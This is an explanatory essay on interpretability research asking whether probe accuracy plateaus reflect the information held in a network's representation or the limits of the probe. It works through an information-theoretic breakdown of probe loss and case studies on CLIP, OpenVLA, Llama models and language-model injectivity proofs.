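# Do probe performance ceilings reflect the information in a representation or the limits of the probing method?

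## What a probe is and what can hold its score down

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors. When a language model receives a sentence, each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The vector of activations at a given layer and position is the network's representation of the input there. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them stands for, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a representation carries some property of the input. The probe tries to predict that property from the vector, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true.

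A probe's score usually rises for a while and then stops. For example, a probe might identify the part of speech correctly 88% of the time, and nothing the researcher tries raises that to 89%. The representation may hold no more information about part of speech, or it may hold more in a form that this probe cannot use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the same two explanations for low accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found this ambiguity in earlier work, where authors took a low score to mean that the property was absent or unusable. Which explanation is right matters because researchers use probe scores as evidence about what a network encodes, at which layer, and from what point in its training.

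### Building and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to every layer and compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. To keep the probes from changing what they measured, Alain and Bengio blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, so only the probes learn from it.

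Their probe is a linear probe, which computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation. Each row of the matrix W holds one weight per activation, so every class gets one weighted sum of the activations plus a constant from b. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the output. The one in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) computes softmax(W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂) with 50 hidden units, where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. This nonlinearity lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can capture.

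Alain and Bengio had a practical reason to use linear probes. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a well-run fit ends close to the best linear probe for the training data. Multi-layer probes don't have this guarantee.

One of the probes in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has to tell sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral partners ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"). The dataset has 240 such pairs. The experiment runs each sentence through the language model OLMo-2 1B and, at each of the model's 16 layers, stores the average of the activations over all tokens. A single linear unit then trains on the stored vectors for 50 passes, and its accuracy on held-out sentences is the score. Storing the vectors saves time. With the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio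 could run about 100 images a second through the network but could read stored activations for 6,000 a second from disk.

Most experiments also involve choosing among several probes or layers, and a researcher who chooses using the test data will overstate the result. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) picks the layer on a separate development set (layer 10 of 16 for Llama-3.2-1B). *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which probes models of DNA sequences, sets aside a tenth of the training data for such choices and uses the test set only for the final figure.

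The score is often accuracy, but the probe is trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. The loss for each example is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and the total loss is the average over examples. An example's loss is 1 bit if that probability is one half, about 0.014 bits if it is 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it is 1%. Bits are more useful than accuracy for the question here because they add up, so we can calculate how many are missing and where they were lost.

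### What was increasing when the score went flat

A plateau is where the score stays flat while something else increases. What increases differs between studies, and may be the number of training steps. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried more than 10,000 settings of MLP probes for part of speech. Stopping before about 24,000 steps could hurt a probe's quality, and training longer added little.

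The number of labelled examples may also limit a probe's score. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a probe to steer a language model towards factual answers. Tripling the labels from 1,000 to 3,000 lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 48.5 to 47.7 with Llama-3.1, and raised it slightly with two other models. This score is for the whole system, so it is only indirect evidence about the probe. Enlarging the probe, say from 50 hidden units to 500, can also bring no gain.

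Probe performance can also plateau across different representations, either from layer to layer or over the course of the network's training. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for places and dates whose performance levels off about halfway through the network. To measure performance over training, researchers fit a new probe at each saved checkpoint. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for morally loaded words averaged about 94% across the layers by step 4,000, then stayed around 95% until step 36,000, the last checkpoint in the series.

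These flat curves are easy to confuse. A flat curve over probe training steps suggests that further training on the same data would improve the probe little, but more labelled examples or an added hidden layer could still raise accuracy sharply. A flat curve over checkpoints is different again, because each point has both a new representation and a new probe.

The height of the plateau also matters. Reblitz-Richardson ran four tasks. At the last checkpoint, probe accuracy was 96% and 98% on the two tasks that depend on a single word, and 77% on the two that require combining several words. When accuracy is close to 100%, the network may keep changing, but the score can no longer show it. At 77%, the score still has plenty of room to rise. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the network encodes these properties only that well, or whether a linear probe on averaged activations would stop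 at about 77% however good the representation was.

### Four places where the bits can go

Let T be the label, X the input and R the representation that the network computes from X. The entropy of the label, H(T), is the average loss, in bits, of an ideal predictor that knows only how common each label is. For two equally common labels, it is 1 bit. H(T|R) is the ideal predictor's average loss when it also sees R, and the difference H(T) − H(T|R) is the mutual information I(T;R).

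Zhu and Rudzicz write the expected loss L of a probe as

L = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true probabilities given R. KL is never negative, so L is at least H(T|R), and from this Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, get a lower bound on the mutual information.

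Both halves of the formula split once more. The first half, H(T) − I(T;R), is H(T|R). Since the network computes R from X, anyone who has X has R as well, so H(T|X) equals H(T|X,R). Subtracting gives H(T|R) − H(T|X) = H(T|R) − H(T|X,R), and the right-hand side is by definition I(T;X|R), the information about the label that X would still add for someone who already has R. As for the KL half, let B be the smallest expected loss that any member of the probe family can reach, the family being all the functions the probe may choose from (all linear classifiers, for example). Then

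L = H(T|X) + I(T;X|R) + (B − H(T|R)) + (L − B).

None of the four parts can be negative. (The loss on one finite test set can still land a little to either side of L by luck.)

**Label uncertainty, H(T|X),** is the uncertainty about the label that remains even given the complete input. It arises when annotators disagree or when the label depends on something the input leaves out, and no network or probe can remove it. Using small transformers trained on simulated sets of medical-style studies, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that ignoring this limit can make a representation look worse than it is. When Garg changed the mix of noise in the simulation, the probe's R², the share of the target's variance that it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best R² possible from the full input, which Garg could calculate exactly, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to that maximum, the probe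 did about as well as before.

**Information lost on the way**, I(T;X|R), consists of bits that the input contains and the representation lacks. A network that discards word order somewhere will lose properties that depend on it. The researcher can also cause the loss, because R is whatever the probe receives, which in Reblitz-Richardson's recipe is an average over tokens. Alain and Bengio averaged each ResNet-50 channel over the whole picture to keep the probes small, which left the probe on the raw image with three numbers, one per colour. Its error was 0.99, against 0.31 at the last layer they probed, and some of that gap must come from the averaging.

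**The limits of the probe family** add B − H(T|R) to the loss. This gap is information in R that an ideal predictor would use but no member of the family can. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines B as the smallest expected loss within a stated family of predictors. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network with random weights on handwritten digits and found that the error fell from 8% on the input to 2% after the first layers. A layer cannot add information about the digit, so the random layers must have put the same information, or less of it, into a form that a linear probe handles better.

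**Finite data and imperfect optimisation, L − B.** The researcher never gets the best probe in the family, only the one that a training run found from a limited set of examples. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) compared linear probes on 169 pretrained image networks, and two of these show how large the resulting loss can be. With all the ImageNet labels, probes on the two networks scored 76% and 74%. With three labelled images per class, they scored 37% and 63%. The networks had not changed, so the first one's 39-point drop came from training the probe on less data.

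The last two parts closely resemble error terms in learning theory. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) splits a classifier's excess error into approximation error, which comes from the family, and estimation error, which comes from the sample. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits Bottou and Bousquet with adding a separate term for incomplete optimisation, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses all three. Dubois and colleagues use a different, four-part split. Their "representation usability" error covers everything that goes wrong because of how the network learned, so it combines information that the network discarded with information that it stored awkwardly. Interpreting a plateau requires separating the two.

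What the experimenter sees is the total. Suppose that two labels are equally common and a probe levels off at a loss of 0.40 bits, which is roughly the loss of a probe that is right 92% of the time and always reports 92% confidence. Here are four invented situations that would all produce it:

| Situation | Label uncertainty | Lost before R | Probe family | Data and optimisation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
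| Noisy labels | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Network discards information | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Information in an awkward form | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Poorly trained probe | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The representation holds 0.65 bits about the label in the first two rows and 0.95 in the last two. The first two rows still support opposite conclusions about the network, because it kept all the available information about the label in one and lost 0.30 bits in the other. A larger probe family helps in the third row but does almost nothing in the first two. It can also enlarge the fourth part, because a more flexible probe can more easily memorise its training examples. Researchers measure this risk with control tasks, which use random labels.

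In one case, the total does show where some of the loss comes from. Most families include a probe that ignores the representation and reports how common each label is. That probe's loss is H(T), so B cannot exceed H(T) in these families. If a trained probe's loss settles clearly above H(T), the excess must come from its data or its optimisation.

Real experiments can very closely resemble the table. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a number O that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label whose probability depends only on O². A logistic probe on O can slope up or down but cannot rise on both sides of zero, so the best one predicts a constant. It loses 0.037 bits compared with a probe that also receives O². Since O² adds no information to O, this loss belongs entirely to the third part.

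In an experiment with vision transformers, the same researchers drew artificial labels from a known function of the network's confidence and trained an MLP probe on that confidence. The probe family contained the function, so the third part was zero. When they kept the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, its test loss was 0.038 bits above that of the true function. Keeping the version with the lowest validation loss cut the excess to 0.001 bits. The 0.038-bit excess is almost the same size as the shortfall in the earlier example, which no amount of training would have removed. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for using probe loss as an estimate of H(T|R): proper training until convergence, and "a good model family to begin with".

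### A property that a linear probe misses entirely

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let a representation R consist of two independent bits a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the label T be their XOR. R then determines T, so it holds the full 1 bit of information about the label, H(T|R) = 0, and the first two parts of the loss are zero.

Plotted on a plane, the four possible representations are the corners of a square. The opposite corners (0,0) and (1,1) have label 0, and the other two have label 1. A linear probe gives each corner a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 if the score is positive. The sums s(0,0) + s(1,1) and s(0,1) + s(1,0) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. To get all four corners right, the first sum would have to be zero or less and the second positive, so at least one corner is always wrong. The rule "predict 1 if a + b is more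 than 0.5" fails only at (1,1), so the best linear probe scores 75%.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does not get even three of the four corners right. It minimises cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Using a + b − 0.5 as the score gives an average loss of 1.13 bits, worse than the 1 bit for always answering "fifty-fifty", because the one wrong corner adds more loss than the three right ones remove. No other choice of weights beats 1 bit either. The loss at a corner is a convex function of its score, so the average loss over a pair of opposite corners is at least the loss at their average score. Both pairs have the same average score, m, which is the score at the centre of the square. Lowering m reduces this minimum loss for one pair and raises it for the other, and the average over both pairs is smallest at m = 0, where it is exactly 1 bit.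 The probe reaches 1 bit only when every score is zero, which means zero weights.

So the best linear probe by this measure gives the representation zero weight. More training steps and more labelled examples both bring the weights closer to zero. The third part accounts for the full bit of loss, and the curve looks the same as it would for a representation of pure noise.

An MLP probe with two hidden units solves the task. The first unit computes a + b, the second computes a + b − 1, and both replace negative values with zero. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, so a threshold at 0.5 gives 100% accuracy. Larger output weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A quadratic probe also works, since a + b − 2ab takes the same four values. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) arrange probes in a hierarchy of polynomials,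 with linear probes at degree 1 and quadratic probes at degree 2.

The example extends to N independent, balanced bits, where the label records whether the number of ones is odd. Every polynomial of degree below N is uncorrelated with that label, so a logistic probe built on such polynomials again does best with zero weights and a loss of 1 bit. At degree N, the probe can classify every case correctly. With six bits, raising the degree from 1 to 5 leaves the best loss at 1 bit, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the bits contain no information about the label.

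Linear probes may do better on real networks than on the two-bit example. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that language models often contain a direction for the XOR of two features alongside the features themselves, and a linear probe can use that direction. The two-bit example shows that a linear probe can miss a property that the representation fully determines, but only experiments on trained networks can show how often they store properties that way.

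## The case that a plateau shows what the representation contains

The XOR example is a reason to distrust any low score from a linear probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the usual rule that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe couldn't decode the property from the activations at that point in the network. Researchers still often conclude that a network has lost information, and sometimes they have good grounds. They argue by elimination that if the labels, the probe family and the probe's training can't account for the missing bits, the representation must lack them.

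### Ruling out the probe

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so a bad starting point or an unlucky run seldom explains the ceiling. With few training examples, though, the probe that fits them best can still be far from the best linear probe for new data.

To rule out the probe family, researchers try a second one. Suppose that a linear probe and an MLP probe train on the same vectors and labels. Let B again be the lowest expected loss in each family, and let E be the loss that finite data and imperfect optimisation add. The difference between the two probes is

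L(linear) − L(MLP) = [B(linear) − B(MLP)] + [E(linear) − E(MLP)].

The first bracket can't be negative, because a wide enough MLP can copy any linear probe. If z is the linear probe's weighted sum, two hidden units can compute max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), and the output layer can recover z by subtracting the second from the first. So if the two probes level off at the same loss, either both brackets are zero or the MLP gains exactly as much from its flexibility as it loses by being harder to train. Such an exact match would be a coincidence, and a bigger one if a third and a fourth family of probes also levelled off at the same loss. The simpler explanation is that the representation had no non-linear structure for the MLP to find.

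The researcher also needs evidence that the probes could have scored higher. Usually this means showing that the same probes, with the same examples and labels, do better on another input, such as an earlier layer or plain word counts. If they do, the labels are clean enough to allow the higher score, and the sample is large enough to learn the task from at least one kind of vector.

### Spatial relations in CLIP

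A recent experiment by Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, comes close to meeting all these conditions. They probed CLIP, which matches images with captions by turning each into a vector and comparing the vectors. Their captions describe a scene in up to five template sentences, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich." Each caption is paired with a copy in which one spatial relation is changed, for instance from "on" to "beneath". They trained the probe to name the relation using only the original captions, then tested it on the edited ones.

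Their metric, EICS (Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability), is the share of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new relation, minus the share expected by chance. With 16 relations, chance is 1/16, so guessing scores about 0 and a perfect probe scores 0.938.

Garg and Shani trained probes on 1,196 captions and tested them on 242. The probes used the vector at the end-of-text token, which CLIP uses to represent the whole caption when comparing it with an image. On the final layer of the ViT-B/32 version, logistic regression got 31 captions right and scored 0.066, while an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units got 36 right and scored 0.086. A linear probe on a bag of words, which counts the words and ignores their order, got 102 right and scored 0.359.

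| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (final) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 |

In the table, the MLP scores almost five times as high as the linear probe at layer 2, so a researcher using only linear probes would have badly underestimated that layer. By layer 10 the advantage is gone. The MLP's fall from 0.214 to 0.086 is arguably better evidence than the comparison with word counts, because both vectors come from the same token and have 512 activations.

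Garg and Shani then averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of the relation word, and a linear probe on this average scored 0.933. They conclude that the summary vector loses the relation. They consider a non-linear explanation unlikely but don't rule it out.

The controls support a weaker conclusion. On the bag of words, the MLP scored 0.218 and the linear probe scored 0.359, so the MLP learned poorly from 1,196 captions. It may have learned poorly from the final layer too, in which case 0.086 understates how much information the vector contains.

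The long captions also make the probe's task harder, because a five-sentence caption can name several relations and the probe has to identify the one the label concerns. A probe on the relation word's own tokens avoids this problem because the researchers have already picked out the right word. When Garg and Shani cut each caption down to the edited sentence, the summary vector's score rose from 0.066 to 0.487, while the bag of words reached the maximum of 0.938. The summary vector's score was then 52% of the bag-of-words score, compared with 18% for the long captions. That is still a large loss, but "destroy" is too strong.

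In an earlier experiment, reported in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) used a far more powerful decoder on the same version of CLIP. They trained the language model T5-large on about three million captions to reproduce each caption from its single CLIP vector. It reproduced 13.2% of the test captions exactly, and 6.2% of captions like "a cat to the left of a dog". With vectors from a different encoder, it reproduced 92.9%. T5 can therefore recover a whole caption from one vector, but Kamath and colleagues had trained that encoder to produce vectors T5 could decode, so the result doesn't show that T5 could decode whatever format CLIP uses. Exact match is also a harsh measure. Even for captions as simple as "a cat", the score was 3.0%, partly because the decoder tended to add details.

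Such failures can be misleading, as another property of CLIP shows. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP keeps track of which object has which attribute. When CLIP had to choose between an image's correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet linear probes on the text vectors identified a given object's attribute with 99% to 100% accuracy, on combinations absent from the probes' training data. Kamath and colleagues' decoder had reproduced only 17.8% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog". The two results are compatible, because choosing among eight attributes is much easier than reproducing a caption. But the probe results show that the decoder didn't fail because CLIP's text vectors lack this information. Koishigarina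 and colleagues didn't test spatial relations, so their results don't contradict Garg and Shani's finding.

### Forty-eight comparisons in a robot model

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) compared the two families many more times in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The probes predicted how the model's embedding of the scene, its initial encoding of the image, would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Their inputs were activations from four layers, averaged over the image patches.

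The linear probe had the higher R² in 42 of 48 comparisons and the MLP in 6. At the 95% confidence level, the linear probe was better in 13 comparisons and the MLP in none, and the two did not differ significantly in the other 35. Molinari and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model stores the information linearly.

The 13 linear wins weaken that inference. The first bracket in the equation can never favour the linear probe, so its wins must come from the second, which means that limited data or imperfect optimisation hurt the MLPs more. If this effect was large enough to put the MLP significantly behind in 13 comparisons, it could also have hidden a real gain in some of the 35 ties. The MLP took 4,096 activations as input and had a hidden layer twice as wide, so its first layer had more than 33 million weights, and all the data came from 400 episodes.

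Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that so few episodes may have put the MLPs at a disadvantage. R² was higher on the training data than on the test data, which they read as evidence against under-training, but overfitting also produces this gap. On one set of tasks, the best one-step probe, which was linear, explained 14% of the variance in the training data and 9% in the test data. More episodes might therefore raise the scores of both the linear probes and the MLPs.

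Their main control was a probe on the embeddings, which did worse than the probes on the activations. This supports their claim that OpenVLA computes something about future states. The comparison is weak evidence about a ceiling, because testing for one requires an input on which the same probes do better. Averaged activations can support high scores in robot models. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) reached an R² of 0.95 with a linear probe on another model, π0.5, but they predicted how much of the task remained, which may be far easier.

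### A plateau across the layers of a 70B model

In the third example, the probe's score levels off with depth. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 100 requests, each containing a mild conflict of values. A panel of other language models labeled 42 of the responses as clarifying questions or something similar, and the other 58 as substantive. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which kind of response the model would give.

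With 8,192 activations and 100 examples, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly. To guard against overfitting, Jalal-Kamali used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, used cross-validation to keep the test prompts out of both the fitting and the choice of penalty, and reran the procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to measure how well it would score by chance. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

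Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model might represent that. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the same prompts, and the probe reached 0.72. Jalal-Kamali concludes that prompt ambiguity doesn't explain the whole 14-point margin, but cautions that the larger model may extract more detail from the same prompts.

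This is a sensible reading of the rise. The labels, prompts and probe family stay the same from layer to layer, so the improvement must come from the activations, which either hold more information about the coming response or hold it in a more convenient form. It is less clear that the height of the plateau shows what the activations contain. One prompt moves balanced accuracy by about a point, so the range from 0.83 to 0.87 amounts to roughly four prompts. Jalal-Kamali tried only one probe family and trained each probe on about 80 prompts. Unstable labels probably don't explain much of the shortfall, since 48 of 50 responses got the same label when Jalal-Kamali generated them again. More prompts might well push the plateau above 0.87. The small model's score can't settle this, because it only shows how much a weaker model gets from the prompts.

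Jalal-Kamali also tested whether the model uses the information. Removing one direction from the activations cut the number of clarifying responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the prompts, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. So the direction affects the response, but other directions could still hold information that the probe missed.

### When several families fail together

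Agreement among probes rules out better decoding only by the probe families that the researcher tried. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of model and task. In 10 of them, two simple decoders failed to find the answer in the activations, even though adding a vector to the activations could steer the model towards the task. An MLP probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10. None of the decoders tried recovered it in the other 5, so it remains unknown whether another decoder would.

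Different families of probes can also share a limit set by the dataset rather than the network. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes that detect the demographic group a text is about. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If only 30% of the sentences in each class mention the group and the rest carry no clue, the best possible AUC under their model is 1 − 0.7²/2, or about 0.76, however well the network separates the sentences that do mention it. This limit would apply to linear probes, MLPs and any other probe. Hai and Li also argue that a null result from a small sample may need to be reported as "underpowered".

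Higher probe scores on other inputs don't show that the representation is causing a plateau if those inputs are easier. For the image model DINOv3-base, *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports that a linear probe, an MLP and a small transformer all get worse from moderate to intense cases, and attributes this to the frozen representation. That may be right, but the intense images might also contain less of the information that any method would need. This happened in the simulation in *How High Is 0.6?*, where a change in the noise lowered the best possible score. Garg (not the Garg of the CLIP study) used linear, MLP and decision-tree probes, and that limit applied to all of them. The network's own prediction error also rose at least twelvefold, so a degraded representation would have seemed the natural explanation if the maximum had not been known.

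Finally, a probe tests one place in the network. In CLIP, the relation is almost perfectly readable at its own word, but the summary vector holds much less of it. Image matching uses only the summary vector, so that loss matters for matching. Garg and Shani found a similar gap in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images in words. The score was 0.115 at the last token of the prompt and at least 0.86 at the relation word. But LLaVA can attend to every earlier token while it writes its answer, so a low score at the last token doesn't mean that it can't use the relation.

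## The case that a plateau shows only how good the probe is

Pimentel and colleagues start from the standard result that a probe's loss sets a minimum for the information in a representation but no maximum. They argue that a network that gives every input its own representation keeps all the information in the input, however badly probes do. This implies that a low score alone can never show that information is missing, although Garg and Shani took low probe scores as evidence that CLIP's summary vector loses spatial relations. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, a plateau depends on the probe and the labels rather than on information the network has lost.

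### A probe's loss is only a bound

A probe's expected loss is the conditional entropy H(T|R) plus the KL divergence between the true label distribution and the probe's. Let p(t|r) be the true probability of label t given representation r, and q(t|r) the probability the probe assigns. The loss on an example, −log₂ q(t|r), equals −log₂ p(t|r) + log₂ [p(t|r)/q(t|r)]. The first term averages to H(T|R) and the second to the KL divergence.

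KL can't be negative. For any one representation, −KL is the average of log₂ (q/p), with the true probabilities p as weights. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Here the average of q/p is Σₜ p × (q/p), which is at most 1 because the probe's probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so −KL is at most 0. The expected loss therefore never falls below H(T|R), which gives

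I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − expected loss.

If a probe for two equally common labels levels off at a loss of 0.40 bits, the representation holds at least 0.60 bits about the label. If a larger probe gets the loss down to 0.25 bits, the minimum rises to 0.75 bits. In both cases, the representation could still hold the full 1 bit. Since the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, whereas many earlier researchers had recommended simple probes.

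The bound applies to the expected loss on new examples, so a low loss on the training data doesn't prove that the representation holds information about the label. The bound also can't show which of two representations holds more of that information. If the label has one bit of entropy and the best probes have a loss of 0.40 bits on the first representation and 0.25 bits on the second, the first could still hold the full bit and the second only 0.75 bits.

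### When every input has its own representation

The stronger claim rests on the data-processing inequality. For any function c, c(R) holds no more information about the label than R does, because c(R) is computed from R alone.

Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector twice, so two vectors are equal only if they come from the same position in the same sentence. The vectors of a sentence S then determine S, and an inverse function BERT⁻¹ exists. Using the inequality twice gives

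I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about the label than the sentence does. They can't hold less either, because the inverse computes the sentence from the vectors, so the two amounts are equal. Under the same assumption, a single word's vector also holds this much information, since it too occurs in only one sentence.

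This means that one of the four parts of the loss, the information lost between the input and the representation, is zero. If a probe's loss stops falling at 0.40 bits and label uncertainty accounts for 0.05 bits, the other 0.35 bits must come from the probe family or the probe's training.

The proof requires only that an inverse exists, even if it is hard to compute. Encrypting every sentence with the same secret key also turns different sentences into different outputs. The encrypted text therefore keeps all the original's information about parts of speech, but a probe trained on it would learn almost nothing.

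Pimentel and colleagues gave a weak defence of the assumption itself in 2020. They point out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would coincide with probability zero. This shows only that every sentence could have its own vector. BERT doesn't draw its vectors at random, and a network that outputs zeros for every sentence has just as many vectors available.

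### Proofs for decoder-only language models

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) replaced the assumption with a proof for another kind of model, decoder-only transformers such as GPT and Llama. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The proof shows that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at their last tokens.

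Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. The network's components are real-analytic, meaning a convergent power series describes them around every point, so the distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different vectors, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token on which the prompts differ. The two vectors are therefore equal with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random from an ordinary continuous distribution.

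Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent can't compress a region of weight space that has volume into a set that has none. Training for any finite number of steps therefore has zero probability of moving the weights into that exceptional set and causing a collision. The vocabulary and maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

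They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token vector at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

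Nikolaou and colleagues use this result to build a decoder, SipIt. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small without an error. But SipIt needs the network itself and the vectors at every position, whereas an ordinary probe has only a few thousand labelled vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues have shown that the last vector alone contains the information, but they leave recovering it efficiently to future work.

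#### What the proofs leave out

In a decoder-only model, "Love" has the same vector in "Love is blind" and "Love your neighbour", because the model computes that vector without using any later words. "Love" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second, and no probe on that vector can distinguish the two uses. Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every word's vector is unique therefore fails for these models. A part-of-speech probe on a word's own vector can reach a ceiling because the vector lacks the necessary information, while a probe that also receives the last token's vector has, in principle, the information it needs.

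Averaging can lose information as well. If every word has one fixed vector, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so no probe on the average can recover who bit whom. If the vectors depend on context, the averages would probably differ, but the theorem doesn't cover averages, and the difference might be tiny. Pimentel and colleagues themselves averaged the vectors of the pieces that BERT splits a word into.

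Information can also disappear before or inside the network. Uncased versions of BERT convert their input to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" become identical. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can give many inputs the same output, and the proof excludes them. This matters little for current language models, since all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth activation functions, but it matters more for older image networks. Nikolaou and colleagues call the question open for models that combine text with images or other media, so nobody has proved that CLIP's summary vector identifies its caption. If it does, the vector still contains the relation, and the low scores that Garg and Shani found show only that the relation is hard to read from it.

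Another gap lies between real numbers and the numbers that computers store. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the last-token vectors of Llama and Qwen models to fewer and fewer bits. With 8 bits per activation, no two prompts in the sample had the same vector. With 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. Rounding keeps all the vectors distinct if it moves each by less than half the smallest distance between any two, but 4-bit rounding was too coarse to meet that condition. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and kept the activations at higher precision.

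Even at normal precision, some very long prompts must share a vector. Each Llama-3.1-8B vector has 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, so it can store at most 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts than possible vectors beyond roughly 3,900 tokens. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and ordinary prose needs far fewer bits per token, so this limit hardly affects the short sentences in most probing datasets.

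Von Strauss also notes that the proofs describe an idealised form of training, without the gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates that are common in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention and normalisation are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, and calls language models invertible only in an "input-restricted" sense. This is usually enough for probing, because the vectors all come from real prompts.

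### Eleven languages and some impossible gains

Pimentel and colleagues also ran an experiment, which shows how far a good probe can fall short. They wanted to know how much BERT's vectors add to knowing the word alone. For this they introduced control functions, which take a representation and strip information from it. Theirs replace BERT's vector with a fixed vector for the word, so that "love" gets the same vector as a noun and as a verb. They define the gain as

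G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

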